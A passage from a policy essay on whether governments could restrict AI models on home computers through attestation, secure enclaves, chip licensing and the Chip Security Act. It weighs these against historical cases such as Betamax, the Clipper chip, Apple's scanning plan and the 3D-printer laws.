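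An update that reached only some devices would help more against some threats than others. Manufacturers will have shipped about 200 million AI PCs by the end of 2026. If an update reached 93% of them, the share of its American phones that Samsung recovered, 14 million would be left without it. Limiting the other 186 million could do a good deal to reduce casual misuse, such as harassing people with faked images. It would do very little to stop someone designing a biological weapon, who needs only one machine and would be among the most determined to refuse the update.

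Controls on new devices could be harder to bypass. CNAS proposes a security module that stops a chip from working unless its firmware is up to date and it holds its own current licence. A chip kept offline for too long would stop working, and a licence copied from another chip would be invalid. A flaw in the module's design could still let owners bypass the controls on every chip of that type. CNAS acknowledges that current commercial versions of the technology are not generally designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, which the owner of a home computer always has. CNAS would apply the controls mainly to data-centre chips, with limited versions for consumer cards if governments later restricted exports of those cards.

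*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering paper, says that most proposals for enforcing limits in hardware are still policy ideas rather than designs that someone could build. It also says that the simplest one, a switch that shuts down the whole chip, would stop everything else running on the system. On a home computer, that could include the display. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record how much arithmetic it does, but Ansari considers them a weak basis for enforcement because Nvidia designed them to find faults and software can access them through the chip's firmware.

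CNAS estimates that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure module. Ansari adds four years, taken from earlier research, for enough of the chips to come into use. If home computers last six years, replacing 80% of them takes 4.8 years, or between 6.3 and 8.8 years including development. If chip companies began in December 2026 and put the module in every new PC, 80% of home computers would have it between the spring of 2033 and the autumn of 2035. One in five would still lack the module, and anyone who wanted to avoid it could buy one of those second-hand.

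## Attestation and secure enclaves as means of enforcement

An owner who keeps one PC offline can ignore every firmware update, but probably still wants to play online games or use a bank's app on some device. Attestation lets the companies behind such services check a device before serving it. A government could order them to refuse computers that lack approved controls on AI, which would put pressure on owners without anyone altering their machines. How much pressure depends on what the owner would lose.

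### How attestation works

Suppose a game company wants to know whether a player's PC is running an unmodified copy of Windows. Asking the PC is no use by itself, because modified software can send the same answer as the genuine kind. The company needs a record that the software could not have changed. Attestation provides one in five steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker puts a private key into a security chip, where software can use the key but cannot read it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The root of trust consists of this key and the first code the PC runs, which nobody can rewrite.
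2. When the PC starts, that first code takes a fingerprint of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after, and so on. The security chip combines the fingerprints into a single number, the measurement.
3. The game company's server sends the PC a random number. The chip signs the random number together with the measurement, and the PC sends back the signed report.
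4. The server checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with those of software the company accepts.
5. The server lets the player in or refuses.

An outsider checks the signature to confirm that the report came from a genuine device, whereas with a firmware update the device does the checking. The device therefore needs its own private key. The random number stops a modified PC from reusing a report it saved while it was still running approved software.

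The security chip builds up the measurement like this:

new measurement = H(old measurement, fingerprint of the next program)

H is a function that turns any input into a number of fixed length, and nobody can find a second input with the same result. A toy version multiplies the old measurement by ten, adds the new fingerprint, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. A PC that loads programs with fingerprints 4, 7 and 2 goes from 0 to 4, then to 47, then to 84. Replacing the second program with one whose fingerprint is 8 changes the final number to 94. Loading the original three in the order 7, 4, 2 gives 63. Software can add to the measurement, but only a restart clears it, so an unauthorized program cannot erase the record of its own loading.

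If a PC loads five programs at start-up and the company accepts four versions of each, the server has to recognise 4⁵ = 1,024 combined measurements. Real systems therefore also send a separate fingerprint for each program, which leaves the server only 5 × 4 = 20 to recognise. Recognising the fingerprints is easy for a games console, which comes from one maker in a few versions, but much harder for desktops that owners have assembled from a dozen companies' parts.

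The record also contains little about what the owner does after start-up. To report on AI models, the operating system would have to fingerprint every model file before loading it and include the fingerprint in the attestation. A fingerprint identifies one exact file, so even a slightly adjusted model has a different one. A list of banned models would therefore miss nearly all the variants. The checker would need a list of approved models and would have to refuse everything else, including thousands of harmless models that hobbyists have made.

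### What a failed check costs the owner

Attestation only gives the checker information, so the checker's influence comes entirely from what it can withhold. In the example, the server can keep the player out of the game, but the PC otherwise keeps working.

| What the owner wants | Who checks | What happens if the device fails |
|---|---|---|
| To play online | Game company | The server refuses the connection |
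| To use a banking app | Bank, through the phone's software maker | The app refuses to run or limits payments |
| To stream a film at full quality | Streaming service | The service sends a lower resolution |
| To read work email | Employer | The company network stays closed |
| To run a model saved on the device | Nobody | Nothing |

Some of these checks are already enforced. Call of Duty: Black Ops 7, released in November 2025, requires PC players to have a TPM security chip and Secure Boot. People comply because they want to play the game they bought. Someone who runs a downloaded model offline doesn't need to connect to a server, so there is no connection to block if their device fails a check.

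A government could order banks and game companies to refuse any PC that runs unapproved models. An owner with one PC would then give up the models if the services were worth more to them, but they could also buy a second PC and keep both. They would therefore give up the models only if the models were worth less to them than the price of the second PC, however valuable the services are. A used PC with a suitable graphics card might cost $800, which could deter someone who is merely curious but would not deter a criminal who expects to earn $10,000 from a model. It would also be strange to close someone's bank account over software that has nothing to do with banking.

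Some uses of local AI depend on other people's servers. A software agent that books flights or answers email needs accounts, and the companies that provide them could require attestation before letting an agent in. Employers have even more control because they own the machines. According to IDC, the controls that Nvidia and Microsoft added to Windows let a company's administrator specify what an agent may reach and which requests must stay on the PC. Attacks on computer systems also need a connection, but they mostly target servers that accept traffic from anyone.

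Regulators could gain more influence over AI on consumer devices if leading AI companies began to sell models that run on them. According to IDC, as of June 2026 no leading company had offered a subscription that splits the work between the customer's PC and the company's data centres. A company that did would probably want to encrypt the weights and send the key only to devices that passed an attestation check, since anyone who copied the weights could stop paying. Regulators could then set conditions through the company, as they can for cloud services. Their influence would depend on how much better the paid model was than the best open-weight model that could run on the same machine.

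A chip could also need permission by design. One proposal for licensed chips, which Ansari describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, would cut a graphics processor to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. A home computer producing 30 tokens a second would drop to one token every three seconds or so. Another design spreads thousands of small off-switches across the chip, so that nobody could disable them all in one place. With 10,000 switches of about 40,000 transistors each, the share of an H100's 80 billion transistors would be

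(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

A gaming card like the RTX 4090 has almost as many transistors as an H100, so chip space isn't the obstacle. Ansari does think 40,000 transistors per switch is a tight budget once designers add protection against electrical interference and attackers who measure the chip's power use. Nobody has manufactured either of the two leading designs for metering and switching off chips, or tested one against a physical attack.

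### Secure enclaves and the person who holds the device

Attestation of the whole PC requires the checker to trust everything that loaded at start-up. A secure enclave reduces that to one small program. The processor keeps the program's memory encrypted with a key that never leaves the chip, so the operating system can start and stop the program but cannot read its data. The processor also measures the program and signs a report about it. A film company, for example, can wait for a valid report before it sends a film's decryption key, and the enclave then decrypts the film without exposing the key to the rest of the PC.

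Companies that rent cloud computers use the same technology to protect their data from the data centre's owner. The enclave in Nvidia's H100, which Ansari considers the most relevant to AI, serves this purpose. Its root of trust is a set of keys that Nvidia builds into the chip during manufacture, and the chip starts only firmware with a valid signature. Newer enclave designs protect a whole virtual machine rather than a single program, which would suit a large AI model better.

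Guards and locked doors keep most attackers away from the hardware in a data centre, but an enclave in a home device must resist the device's owner, who can take it apart. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the technology's industry group, generally treats sophisticated physical attacks as outside what these systems are meant to stop, according to Ansari. In 2025 researchers published attacks that defeated the leading designs when the attacker had physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD responded that they had not promised to protect against such attacks. A government that used these enclaves to control device owners would be relying on protection that their makers do not claim to provide.

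Manufacturers can build chips that resist tampering by the people who hold them, within limits. Bank cards and payment terminals already use such chips, but the protection requires space, power and design effort. It also works best when an attacker gains little from each device. A thief who breaks one bank card gets the money in one account, whereas someone who extracts a model's weights from one enclave can give copies to everyone.

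Ansari argues that controls on AI chips don't have to be unbreakable. Against companies and criminals, they have to make evasion more expensive than compliance. Against states, they have to leave signs of tampering that an inspector would find, the standard used by international nuclear inspectors. Tamper evidence suits a treaty under which inspectors visit declared sites, but it helps little with home computers, because nobody will ever inspect most of them.

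Enclaves can also become less secure with age. They rely on encryption methods built into the hardware, and if cryptographers later find a weakness in one, the owner may need a new chip. A legal requirement that depended on today's enclaves could fail while the devices containing them were still in use.

### Intel's SGX and Ultra HD Blu-ray

Intel began building an enclave technology called Software Guard Extensions (SGX) into ordinary PC processors in 2015. The companies behind Ultra HD Blu-ray, a mass-market 4K disc format, wanted stronger protection than older Blu-ray discs had, so licensed software would play the films only on PCs that had an Intel processor with SGX. PCs that met the conditions arrived in 2017. AMD's processors had no SGX, so their owners could not use licensed playback.

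Intel then dropped SGX from its consumer processors, beginning with the 11th generation, which reached desktops in 2021, but kept it in its Xeon server chips. Few consumer programs had used SGX, and Ansari lists a series of published flaws in it. New PCs could no longer play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, including ones their owners had already bought. CyberLink, which made the main licensed playback software, advised customers who still wanted to watch the discs to keep their older processors. Stand-alone disc players and games consoles were unaffected.

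The film companies' rule depended on SGX, a feature they did not control. The rule remained after the feature was dropped, so paying customers with new computers lost out. People who downloaded illegal copies, which were circulating by the end of 2017, did not need SGX. A similar AI rule, allowing certain models to run only inside a particular enclave, would depend on chip makers keeping that enclave in their products while the rule lasted. They might drop it for ordinary business reasons. A government could require them to keep it, but might then be requiring millions of people to buy a technology with known flaws.

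Intel sold SGX in consumer processors for about six years, roughly as long as we assumed a PC lasts. On that assumption, about half of the PCs sold with SGX would still be working three years after sales ended. A government that wanted to rely on a similar feature would have to decide while the feature was common, which might be for only a few years.

### Windows 11 and the security chip

Microsoft had more success with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip or protected part of the processor that stores the keys and start-up measurements used in attestation. Microsoft began requiring TPM 2.0 in new Windows PC models in 2016, and most buyers probably never noticed. In October 2021 it made the TPM a requirement for Windows 11. It also restricted Windows 11 to processors from about 2018 onwards, which excluded many PCs that had a TPM.

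The rule began to affect people seriously when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025. Canalys, a market research firm, had estimated in 2023 that about 240 million PCs would be unable to move to Windows 11, nearly as many as manufacturers ship in a year. Their owners could buy a new PC, switch to another operating system or keep using Windows 10 without regular security updates. Some installed Windows 11 anyway, against Microsoft's advice. Microsoft also offered households another year of Windows 10 security updates, which suggests it did not want to abandon so many customers at once.

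Collingridge's advice to favour decisions that can be corrected later would support something like the 2016 requirement. Microsoft required the hardware in new PCs, let it spread for five years and only then made something depend on it. By the six-year formula, only a sixth of the PCs in use in 2021 would have predated the requirement. Few people object to a component that does nothing yet, but a legislature that copied this approach for AI controls would meet more suspicion because it would have to explain in public what the component was for.

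Because of Microsoft's requirement, most recent PCs can attest to their start-up software, including nearly all those with enough memory to run a good model. A later government could build on this capability. But Microsoft could enforce its requirement because it controlled the updates people wanted. PCs that don't meet the requirement still start and run AI models, and an owner who replaces Windows with Linux, a free operating system, can keep running them without depending on Microsoft.

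### What Ansari's two surveys found

Many proposals for regulating AI through hardware describe an enclave or an off-switch as if it already existed. Ansari's two 2026 surveys distinguish mechanisms regulators could use now from those engineers still have to invent. Each survey rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement on the same four-point scale, adapted from the readiness levels engineers use for new technology.

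| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' usage records; inspections of data centres; closing a customer's account |
| Near-term | Needs engineering work, perhaps 2 to 3 years | Checking a chip's location by software; attestation for cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but important parts are missing; perhaps 5 to 10 years | Counting a chip's arithmetic; off-switches; attestation that withstands a hostile state |
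| Speculative | An idea with no working version | Several governments jointly approving each training run |

Ansari rated the hardware mechanisms from published research and took the more cautious view when sources disagreed. Companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress than they have published. For the second survey, Ansari had another person independently rate seven of the twenty mechanisms. That person gave the same rating on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Agreement was reasonable for a small sample, but the ratings are still informed judgements.

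Nearly all the controls in the hardware survey that are ready involve a company, a border or a building: cloud providers keep records, customs officials study trade data, and inspectors visit data centres. Controls that would work inside the chip still need research. Ansari gives 18 months to four years for development and four more years for roll-out, so if work began at the start of 2027, these controls would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

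Ansari worries that such controls may come too late. Governments can demand them because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and that leverage will shrink if China and others catch up. Ansari estimates that the opportunity will end around 2032 in the pessimistic case and around 2036 in the optimistic one. In the pessimistic case, even the fastest development would finish slightly late. These dates are rough and apply to data-centre chips.

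The second survey, which covers models in use, gives fifteen mechanisms its top rating, but that rating means only that the technology exists, not that a regulator could rely on it against someone determined to cheat. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Three of the five mechanisms that are not ready would use secure hardware or mathematics to prove to outsiders what a computer had run. These three would be the most useful for checking a computer that no trusted company operates.

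These ratings don't cover consumer devices because the evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which all receive the user's request. The hardware survey cites a warning that lowering the limits on computing power far enough to catch dangerous small models would disrupt a great deal of ordinary academic and business work.

A high rating in either survey is therefore no evidence that a control would work at home. Ansari did not try to rate home controls, so they may still be possible, but anyone who proposes one has no survey to cite and most of the engineering still to do.

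### Consumer chips with limited functions

Games consoles suggest another approach. A PlayStation 5 has 16 GB of memory, as much as many gaming graphics cards, and Sony has sold more than 80 million of them. Measured by memory alone, they are one of the largest stocks of AI-capable devices in the world. But hardly anyone runs a language model on one, because the console starts only software that Sony has approved.

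Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on general-purpose ability, which would steer buyers towards graphics cards with a console-style lock. Most people buy gaming cards to play games, so they would lose little by choosing the locked version. The lock needs only signed software and a root of trust, both of which chip makers know how to build, whereas Plan A would need new hardware that cannot train AI.

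The effect would arrive slowly. Suppose that after the tax begins, 80% of buyers choose a restricted card, and that cards last six years. After three years, half the cards in use would still be old, unrestricted ones. Unrestricted cards would then make up

50% + (20% × 50%) = 60%

of the total, and the share would settle at 20% after six years. Developers, students and researchers would account for much of that fifth. So would anyone planning to misuse a model, since a small tax would not deter them. A smaller market would still make it easier to notice a company or government buying general-purpose cards by the thousand. Aarne and Petrie offer the idea mainly as an obstacle to stockpiling.

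Console makers also earn money on every game sold for their console, so each unlocked machine could lose them sales. Graphics card makers don't have this reason to defend a lock, and if they regarded it as a nuisance, it would probably be weaker than Sony's. A PC's graphics card also has to accept new programs constantly, because every game brings its own, so somebody would have to approve them all or find a quick way to recognise AI.

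A locked device blocks AI models only if whoever approves its software decides to block them. Apple controls which apps an iPhone will install, and its store offers apps that run downloaded open-weight models. Limited-function chips would therefore make it possible to restrict local AI, but would not determine how anyone used that power. Doctorow's objection applies here, because he feared computers that check with somebody else before obeying their owners. The tax at least lets people lawfully buy an ordinary computer, though they pay more for it.

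### Kill switches and the Chip Security Act

The dispute over remote control has been fiercest for data-centre chips. In 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, an American congressman, was planning a bill to address AI chip smuggling. It would have directed regulators to write rules for tracking the chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. On May 15 Foster and seven colleagues introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require makers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

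The draft leaves out the more aggressive half of Foster's plan. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the draft prohibits any feature that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also postpones intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, until officials have studied whether they are feasible, and it excludes consumer hardware and other devices outside data centres.

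Chinese officials warned Nvidia against putting tracking features in its chips and raised the possibility of "backdoors and vulnerabilities", as Vietnam Star reported. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to answer questions about the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied within days that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could exploit such features and that no secret backdoor is good.

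Nvidia's argument is strongest against hidden controls. A licence system that a government announces and opens to outside inspection is not a secret backdoor, but it would still be an attractive target, because an attacker who took it over could disable many computers. The Chinese suspicion is harder to answer, since a system that verifies a chip's location could also disable chips that are in the wrong place. Ansari concludes that the main objection to remote disabling is political. Most states would not accept a foreign government being able to switch off their computers, and even the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

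Aarne and Petrie suggest ways to make a control trustworthy to people who did not design it. Rival countries could review an open design together, or each could supply its own security processor and have the chip lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If someone had tampered with n chips and inspectors examined a fraction p of all those produced, the chance of catching at least one would be

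1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 chips have been altered and inspectors examine one in every thousand chips at random, they have about a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Such inspections might satisfy governments negotiating a treaty, but a household buying a laptop would have to trust someone else's report of the results, as it already does for most of the laptop's parts.

Tracking chips proved easier to accept than switching them off. In December 2025 Nvidia described software that shows data-centre operators where their chips are, among other things. Its use was voluntary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, and Nvidia said the service contained no kill switch (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*). On November 30, 2026, when chief executive Jensen Huang was about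 to face questions in Congress about smuggling, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers over 100,000 data-centre chips.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. Supporters of the Act at the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, point to working prototypes on the H100 and complain that the industry wants proof of worldwide use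 before it will allow any use.

The Act offers three ways to track a chip: inspections of the buildings, written statements from the companies, or signals from the chip itself. The third is a simple form of attestation. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

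Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds is at most 300,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 300 km away and therefore not in China. A smuggler can delay the answer but not speed it up, so the chip can never seem nearer than it is. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

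Again, the method works because the chip's owner has something to lose. A cloud company whose chips stop responding may have to explain why to the American government and might be unable to buy more. A gamer whose card stopped responding would face no consequence unless a law created one, and by then the card might have been resold twice.

By December 5, 2026, Congress was close to passing the Act but had not yet done so. In July lawmakers moved to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, a plan that China denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval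 the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If the Act passes, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. If the final text keeps the draft's exclusion of consumer hardware, gaming cards sold in 2027 will have no new mechanism that a later government could use to check them.

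## Whether owners and makers block later restrictions

The draft Chip Security Act leaves out consumer hardware, so members of Congress can support it without annoying people who own gaming cards. A rule on home computers would be harder to vote for. Political science research on why some arrangements become hard to change once people depend on them helps in judging how much resistance such a rule would meet.

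### How policies and products gain defenders

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviews research on "policy feedback", the ways in which a policy changes later politics. One way is by giving people something to defend. After Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, veterans organised and demanded further increases. The pension policy had helped create an interest group, although interest groups are usually seen as the source of policies.

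Another form of feedback works without anyone organising. People make commitments on the assumption that an arrangement will last, which makes it harder to change. American pensions are Pierson's clearest example. Today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so a switch to private savings would make one generation pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself. That made privatisation infeasible for Ronald Reagan. In Britain, where the equivalent scheme was younger, Margaret Thatcher's government moved much of it to private pensions.

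Pierson adds that lock-in often prevents open conflict, because few people campaign for an alternative that looks hopeless. The lack of any large public fight over home AI in 2026 could therefore mean either that few people care or that few politicians would consider a restriction.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses a game with coloured balls to explain why timing matters. An urn contains one red ball and one black one. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. At every draw,

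chance of red = red balls ÷ all balls

An urn starts with one red ball and one black, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. If the first three draws are red, the urn holds four red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red again is 80%. If the urn already holds 50 of each colour, three red draws raise the chance only to 53 ÷ 103, or about 51%. The final mix can therefore depend mostly on chance in the early draws.

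The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that make technologies behave like the urn. Starting costs are high, users improve with practice, each user benefits when others make the same choice, and people choose the option they expect to win. Local AI fits the third condition best. Programmers write software for the graphics cards that many people own, which makes those cards more useful and attracts more buyers. Local AI fits the first condition less well, because someone who bought a card for games has spent nothing extra on AI.

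Some economists doubt that markets often get locked in to inferior products, since investors can profit by backing a better one before it pays off. Pierson answers that nobody can patent a better institution, that politicians focus on the short term, and that the rules they work under favour the status quo. He expects lock-in to be harder to undo in politics than in markets.

This theory predicts that resistance will depend more on what people have built around local AI than on how many devices manufacturers have sold. A clinic that uses a local model to organize its patient records has made a large commitment to local AI, unlike an office worker whose AI PC has never run a model. Resistance should therefore grow more slowly than sales at first, and then quickly if firms begin to rely on local software agents.

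Broad rules can also unite more opponents than narrow ones. Pierson cites research on the American regulations of the early 1970s, which applied to many industries and led firms with little else in common to form joint lobbying groups. A cap on PC memory could similarly unite gamers, video editors, scientists and computer makers, while a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would give most of them no reason to lobby against it.

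Pierson warned in 1993 that most of the evidence for policy feedback consisted of well-chosen examples, and that nobody knew how common the effects were. The same caution applies to the cases below. They can show whether a large stock of devices was necessary or sufficient to stop a restriction, but not how likely the next restriction is to be stopped.

### Four restrictions that failed

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976, a year after its Betamax video recorder went on sale in the United States. They argued that Sony was responsible when owners copied television programmes. An appeals court agreed in 1981, but the Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984, by five votes to four. The majority held that a company may sell copying equipment that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

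The court found two such uses. Some copyright owners, including the major sports leagues, did not mind people recording their broadcasts, and sport made up 7.3% of Betamax recording, according to trial evidence. The majority also considered it fair to record a programme to watch later, which was what most Betamax owners did.

By 1984 roughly one American home in ten had a video recorder, but the legal test concerned what the machine could do, so a recorder with the same lawful uses and few buyers should have passed too. The number of owners probably mattered more in Congress, which could have overruled the court or taxed recorders and blank tapes. Electronics makers and shops formed the Home Recording Rights Coalition in 1981 to fight such proposals, and Congress never passed them. Recorders became far more common during the eight years the lawsuit lasted.

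An AI-capable device would easily pass the Betamax test because most of what people do with it is lawful. But the ruling interpreted a copyright statute, so it would not stop Congress from passing a new law that restricts computers.

The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993, would have encrypted telephone calls, with two government agencies each holding half of a spare key. Private companies did not have to use it. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of respondents opposed the plan after pollsters described it. The same year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw that would have let users keep the encryption and shut the government out. Few private buyers wanted Clipper phones, and the government had moved on to other proposals by 1996.

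When the US government proposed the Clipper chip, few people owned encrypted telephones, so there was no large group of owners to win over. But people already owned computers that could run free encryption software such as PGP, released in 1991, so anyone who distrusted the chip could use something else. A restricted AI chip would face the same competition from unrestricted PCs, even if their owners never lobbied politicians.

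The broadcast flag rule failed because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lacked the legal authority to impose it. In November 2003 the FCC ordered manufacturers to make digital television equipment obey the flag, a signal that limited copying. The order would have applied only to equipment made from July 2005, so people could have kept using the sets they had. Libraries and digital-rights groups sued, and in May 2005 a federal appeals court unanimously struck the rule down. The judges held that Congress had given the FCC power over broadcasting, but not over what a receiver does with a programme after it arrives. Congress could have granted that power but did not, and the FCC deleted the rule in 2011.

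An agency that tried to regulate home computers under a law about exports could lose in the same way. The legislature would have to act first, giving opponents more time to organise and more votes to influence.

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check pictures for known images of child sexual abuse by comparing digital fingerprints before uploading the pictures to iCloud. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the pictures and could report the account. More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan, mainly because governments might demand that it search for other material. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022.

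Over a billion iPhones were in use, but Apple could have reached most of them with a software update, so the number of phones did not make its scanning plan impractical. If anything, the number alarmed critics, since so many people would have carried a phone that checked their files. No law required the scanning, so Apple was free to give in to the critics. It did introduce a milder feature, which warns children about nude images in messages and does not report anyone to Apple.

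Checking a home computer for banned AI models would also involve comparing files with a list, and would probably meet the same objection. Apple also had an unusually sympathetic purpose, whereas a government looking for model files would have to persuade people that possessing one was dangerous while millions were using similar files for ordinary work.

### Two changes that owners accepted

On June 12, 2009, full-power television stations in the United States stopped broadcasting analogue signals. Tens of millions of older sets could no longer receive programmes through an aerial without extra equipment. The FCC had phased in a requirement for digital tuners in new sets between 2004 and 2007. In early 2006, Congress had set a switch-off date, which it later postponed by four months.

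Each household could claim two $40 coupons towards converter boxes, which typically cost $40 to $80. Cable and satellite customers did not need a box. Nielsen, which measures television audiences, estimated that about 2.5% of households were still unprepared in the week of the switch-off, less than half the share in January.

Congress had set aside up to $1.5 billion for the coupons and added $650 million in 2009. An auction of the freed radio frequencies had raised about $19 billion, so the subsidy took up roughly 11% of the proceeds. The owners also got a good substitute, since a converter box restored their old channels and often added new ones.

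Compensation would achieve much less for AI. If a government offered $800 each for 10 million powerful graphics cards, it would spend $8 billion, nearly four times the television budget, and would have no frequencies to sell. Many people might take the money and use a cloud model, which would be better for most tasks. Anyone who wanted a model without safeguards would keep the card, so the programme would mostly collect cards from people who posed little danger.

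Broadcasters carried out the television switch-off by ending their transmissions, so no one had to enter a home or alter a set to enforce it. Owners who did nothing lost their picture. A downloaded model, by contrast, keeps working whatever its developer does.

The radio scanner law was gentler on existing devices. Early mobile phones sent calls as ordinary radio signals, which hobbyists could hear with scanners. Congress made listening to these calls illegal in 1986, but the authorities could hardly tell who was doing it. In 1992 Congress told the FCC to stop approving scanners that could receive mobile-phone frequencies or be easily altered to do so. Manufacturers and importers had to comply by April 1994, but the FCC's rules expressly allowed people to sell and use approved scanners made or imported before then.

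The restriction placed little burden on hobbyists, who kept their old scanners and could buy new ones for listening to aircraft or the police. It did not end eavesdropping quickly. In December 1996 a couple in Florida used a scanner to pick up a conference call between Republican leaders, including Newt Gingrich, and a recording reached the newspapers. Old scanners finally became harmless because phone companies moved to digital signals. From 2008 the FCC no longer required the companies to run the analogue service.

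Congress could exempt old scanners with little lasting risk because they would become less useful for eavesdropping as the network changed. Old graphics cards become more capable with time, so a similar exemption for AI devices would leave a problem that grows.

### Printers that refuse to make guns

In 2026 New York and California passed laws to restrict 3D printers, another general-purpose machine that people keep at home. Some owners use them to make gun parts without serial numbers. The states want printers to compare each design with a library of known gun parts and block any that is too similar.

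New York's governor signed the first law on May 27, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. The law's text, in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), bans selling or delivering a printer that lacks blocking technology, though licensed gunsmiths can get permission to buy one. California's law, AB 2047, which the governor signed on September 26, also bans selling a printer without the technology or transferring one "for consideration", according to GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026). That phrase covers a sale or a swap but not a gift.

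Neither rule requires owners to change or give up their printers. Moms Demand Action, a gun violence prevention group that supported the California bill, presented the bill's focus on future sales as a way to limit disruption. However, the wording of both rules would also cover sales of used printers, so owners could keep their machines but could not lawfully resell them within the state.

A restriction on reselling AI-capable devices would fall between a rule on new sales and a rule on possession. It would make it harder for someone planning misuse to buy an older graphics card from a shop or a well-known website. Private sales would be hard to police, and owners would object to losing the resale value of an expensive card. The two printer laws provide no evidence on this yet, because both may take years to apply.

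New York officials had 90 days to convene a working group of experts, which then has a year to recommend standards, as Public.Law's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* shows. The state must issue rules within nine months of receiving them, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If everyone takes the full time allowed, the total is

3 + 12 + 9 + 12 = 36 months

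The ban would begin around the second half of 2029. If the experts find the technology infeasible, the state does not have to issue rules until they find it feasible.

California's timetable depends on ASTM International, a private standards body. State officials must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, officials have up to two years to issue guidance, and the sales ban begins one year later. A standard published in June 2029 could therefore lead to a ban as late as the middle of 2032. If there is no standard by July 2029, officials can stop checking.

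Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, calls the law "effectively neutered" because a gun part can have the same shape as a harmless one and he expects that ASTM will never publish a workable standard. But Physna, an Ohio company that sells shape-matching software, told the Associated Press that the technology was ready, in a report carried by ABC News as *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). Both have an interest in the answer, since Stevenson runs a 3D-printing news site and Physna hopes to find customers.

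The California bill passed the Assembly 60–18 in its final form despite opposition, but the legislature had weakened it substantially. An earlier version would have made it a crime to disable the blocking technology, according to a California State Senate analysis, which the final text does not do. The opponents listed in that analysis included hackerspaces (shared workshops for hobbyists), aerospace firms and the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free software. These groups represent far fewer people than there are gamers or PC owners.

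Bill Decker, who leads the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that his group supported both states' legislation even though "it's not going to work". EFF argues that established manufacturers could profit from New York's rules by shutting out new competitors and locking in customers. Makers of AI-capable devices might also accept a rule that raised their rivals' costs if it didn't hurt their own sales.

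Decker estimates that the number of 3D printers in the world has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million. Manufacturers will have shipped more than 60 times that many AI PCs by the end of 2026. Although there are far fewer printers, neither state tried to alter the ones people already owned. Legislators seem to regard it as normal for such rules to exempt existing property, however many people own it.

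### Age signals on existing devices

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, by contrast covers existing devices as well as new ones. It will require operating system providers to let the person setting up a device enter the user's age or date of birth, and to give apps the user's age bracket on request. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, providers have until July 1, 2027 to add the same option to devices set up before 2027.

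| | New York printers | California printers | California age signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Sellers | Manufacturers and sellers | Operating-system providers, app stores and app developers |
| Devices already in use | Owners may keep them unchanged | Owners may keep them unchanged | Providers must add an age setting |
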